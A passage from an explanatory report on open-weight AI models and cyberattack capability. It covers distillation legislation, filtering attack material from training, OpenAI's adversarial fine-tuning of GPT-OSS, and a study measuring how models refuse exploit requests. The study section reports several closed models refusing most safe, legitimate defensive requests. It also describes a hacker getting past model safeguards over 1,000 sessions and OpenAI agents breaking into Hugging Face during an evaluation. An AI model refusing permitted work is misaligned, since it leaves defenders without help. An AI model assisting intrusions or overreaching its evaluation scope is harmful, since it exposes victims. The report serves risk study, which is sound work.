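In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable, according to CNAS. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of the practice.

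Congress has moved more slowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify and punish foreign organisations that copy American models without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it and to put the companies involved on a trade blacklist, so the bill had apparently not become law by then.

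A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models improve. The distinction matters for small models because many of their developers legitimately use teacher models whose weights are public.

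One of the bill's sponsors, George Whitesides, argues that every month of delay gives the US time to build safeguards. Gaining time is a more modest and realistic aim than stopping the spread. None of these measures affects the open teacher models that people already have, but they could keep the next ones weaker for a while if their developers depend on copied text.

### Leaving attack material out of training

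Developers of open models can try to remove dangerous skills before release. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still higher than the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

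The removal took back only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 / 57.5 = 17%

It doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But this may barely hinder an attacker who can try again. If two attempts were independent, the weakened model would succeed at least once 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 90.5% for a single attempt by the stronger version.

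The weakened model still did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at carrying out whole attacks on AISI's simulated networks. We can't tell whether removing the material made any difference there without results for a version trained on the missing material.

One likely reason for the small effect is that attack skill draws on many other skills. In OpenAI's distillation experiment, a student model got better at building exploits by training on a teacher's programming and defensive work, which a filter for attack material would probably let through. Removing that work too would make the model worse at the jobs people want it for.

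OpenAI saw little effect from filtering training data in another dangerous subject, biology. Its open-weight GPT-OSS trained on roughly half as much biology material as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the two did about equally well on biology tests. They find this potentially encouraging, because if removing the material changes little, an attacker may also gain little by putting it back.

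That is less likely to hold for hacking. The Feyospace student models improved with security training that drew heavily on public records of old flaws, so someone who wants to restore missing attack skills has plenty of training material. Missing skills can also hurt defenders, because a model that is worse at triggering a flaw is also worse at confirming that a reported flaw is real.

### Testing what others could make of a model

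Ordinary safety tests show how a model behaves at release. They are a poor guide to what an open-weight model can do after someone else trains it further. So before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of it that it could.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a model like GPT-OSS from scratch. They trained the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, giving it a command line and a web browser. They then tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not trained on and on five simulated networks, four of them easy.

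After training, the model's score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of OpenAI's closed model o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

The researchers also tried distillation, using successful sessions from a forerunner of o3, but it brought no improvement. None of their other methods added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts on a live network would risk discovery.

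The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools, ignoring hints and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues concluded that GPT-OSS did not substantially advance what attackers could do, and this conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release it.

This judgement still looks reasonable for GPT-OSS in August 2025, but it is out of date as a guide to how much security training can add to an open model. Within about a month, the Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo student models had clearly improved at puzzles, and in 2026 training more than doubled the small privilege-escalation model's success rate.

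The later teams used different starting models, and most had much more training material. OpenAI had 264 puzzles and, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The Feyospace students had 164,269 sessions, many about flaws in real programs. OpenAI may also have gained little because GPT-OSS had already been trained extensively as an agent.

A test before release can therefore become outdated while the model is still available. Developers could repeat the test each year with the newest training methods, which would at least warn defenders, even though nobody could withdraw the model. OpenAI also experimented only on the larger GPT-OSS model, so the results are weaker evidence about the 20-billion-parameter version, which fits on a home computer.

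Comparing a new model only with existing ones has another weakness: small increases add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 5 points above the best open model, they raise the best open score by 50 points, though each can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and recommended considering a model's total ability as well as what it adds.

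The US may soon require tests of advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the tests and could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before each release. Separately, the White House has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

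American law has much less power over a Chinese company that publishes a model in China. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the security risks of new models had reportedly not covered open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

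### Using the months before a skill spreads

If restrictions can only delay the spread, much depends on what defenders do with the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so preventing its spread for good would take increasingly intrusive controls. She argues that governments and companies should instead prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between when the best models gain a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available.

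Anthropic applied this idea in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software.

How long that head start lasted depends on the skill. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, with overall security skill comparable to Mythos Preview's or slightly better. By that measure, the head start was very short. But Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 in building exploits, and four to five months passed before an open model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work.

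A simple calculation shows what defenders can gain from a delay. Suppose they need F months to find a flaw and R months to repair it, and that half of the remaining computers then install the repair every h months. If open models can find the flaw after L months, the share of computers still exposed at that point is

2^(−(L − F − R)/h)

The next table uses invented values, with one month to find the flaw in every case.

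| Change | Lag of open models (L) | Time to repair (R) | Time for half to install (h) | Still exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month | 25% |
| Open models two months further behind | 7 months | 2 months | 1 month | 6% |
| Repair in two weeks | 5 months | 0.5 months | 1 month | 9% |
| Installation twice as fast | 5 months | 2 months | 0.5 months | 6% |

In this example, installing the repair twice as fast protects as many computers as delaying open models for another two months. A software company can speed up its updates without the consent of an AI developer in another country, and faster updates also protect against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all. Some computers never install the repair, so the formula overstates protection in this respect.

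Defenders have much less time when a fix is public before users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks within two days, while Mozilla was releasing a new version roughly once a week, so a fix published just after one release could be visible for days before the next. Developers could hold back a security fix's code until the update is ready, but fewer volunteers could then review it. Attackers could also still study the update itself, so users need to install it quickly either way.

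Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, thinks it is too late to restrict dangerous models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published by the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) calls keeping them away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that governments should plan for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies.

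Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers who recovered the hacker's files judged that the models had supplied much of the skill. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their rules, and none of these flags stopped the attacks. Uren doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless, but they are hard to apply because a criminal's request can look exactly like one from a security tester hired by the network's owner. A provider therefore needs to know who is asking and why.

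Uren also believes that the same hacker could now get equally far with Qwen3.6 on a private computer. This is plausible for routine break-ins, but it is a prediction rather than a test result. Restricting access to the strongest models can still delay attackers, because no model that fits on a desktop has yet matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The broader claim that restriction is pointless is therefore too strong, though the delay helps only if people use it to fix vulnerable software.

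### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face needed open models to defend its systems in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into them during a security evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, the leading closed models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. The Next Web reports that one of these was GLM-5.2.

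Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concludes that open models strengthen defence, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated and that companies shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

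SaferAI's tests show both why defenders like open models and why critics worry. GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

Saebo and colleagues measured this difference more carefully. They collected 430 vulnerable programs and security puzzles and, for each one, made separate requests to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept and build an exploit. They treated every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Three security experts judged how much work each proof of concept would leave for an attacker. Their scale runs from proofs that only show the flaw exists to proofs that are practically finished attacks.

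A proof of concept's level on this scale affects how useful it is for building an exploit. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received a proof of concept from the highest level, it built a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 without one. Proofs from the lowest level led to no working exploits.

The researchers counted the two lower levels as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. They then tested seven closed and three open-weight models.

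| Model | Refused safe proofs of concept | Refused risky proofs of concept | Succeeded at risky requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | almost none | almost none | 59.3–63.6% |

(The last column includes requests for exploits.)

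None of the models could reliably distinguish a safe proof of concept from a risky one. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often than the risky ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best closed model by the study's main measure, accepted 72.4% of all safe requests and refused every risky one. A fixed rule that allows explanations and forbids everything else would have done slightly better, at 73.3%.

Claude Opus 5.5 was much stricter and accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests. It refused every request for a proof of concept and nearly half of the requests simply to find and explain a flaw. In a smaller test, it accepted fewer safe requests when they stated an honest purpose, such as defensive work or a student assignment.

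The open models had success rates of 61.9% to 68.2% on safe requests, about the same as on risky ones, so whether their help goes to attack or defense depends on the user.

Two features of the study make closed models look less helpful than they may be in practice. Some providers pass a blocked request to a weaker model. The researchers counted this as a refusal, even though the customer might still have received an answer. The line between safe and risky is also uncertain. When the researchers compared the experts' ratings in pairs, one rating was on the safe side and the other on the risky side in about 18% of cases, so no filter could have satisfied all the experts.

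Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters and automatic switches to other models, rather than from the models explicitly declining. If someone published the weights of such a model, people could run it without most of its protection.

Saebo and colleagues didn't test Qwen3.8-27B or any of the small models trained for attacks. For defenders, the best argument for small models is privacy. A hospital or a bank can have one check its code without sending it to another company. Also, no provider can refuse the work or withdraw the model in the middle of an attack. Small models can also be good enough, as the largest CyberForge student repaired nearly as many real flaws as its closed teacher. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities.

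The same privacy protects an attacker from being noticed or banned, so it matters whether defenders have a good alternative to open models. If closed providers had verified their customers and reliably helped genuine defenders, Hugging Face would have had less need for an open model. Companies that can't share their code with a provider would still need one.

Defenders also have to do more with what a model finds, because an attacker can succeed with one flaw while a defender has to deal with every serious one. Hugging Face has engineers who could set up a large open model during an attack and act on its answers. A hospital with a small IT department may be able to run a 27-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, but it gains little from a list of flaws in its equipment until the manufacturers release fixes and someone has time to install them.
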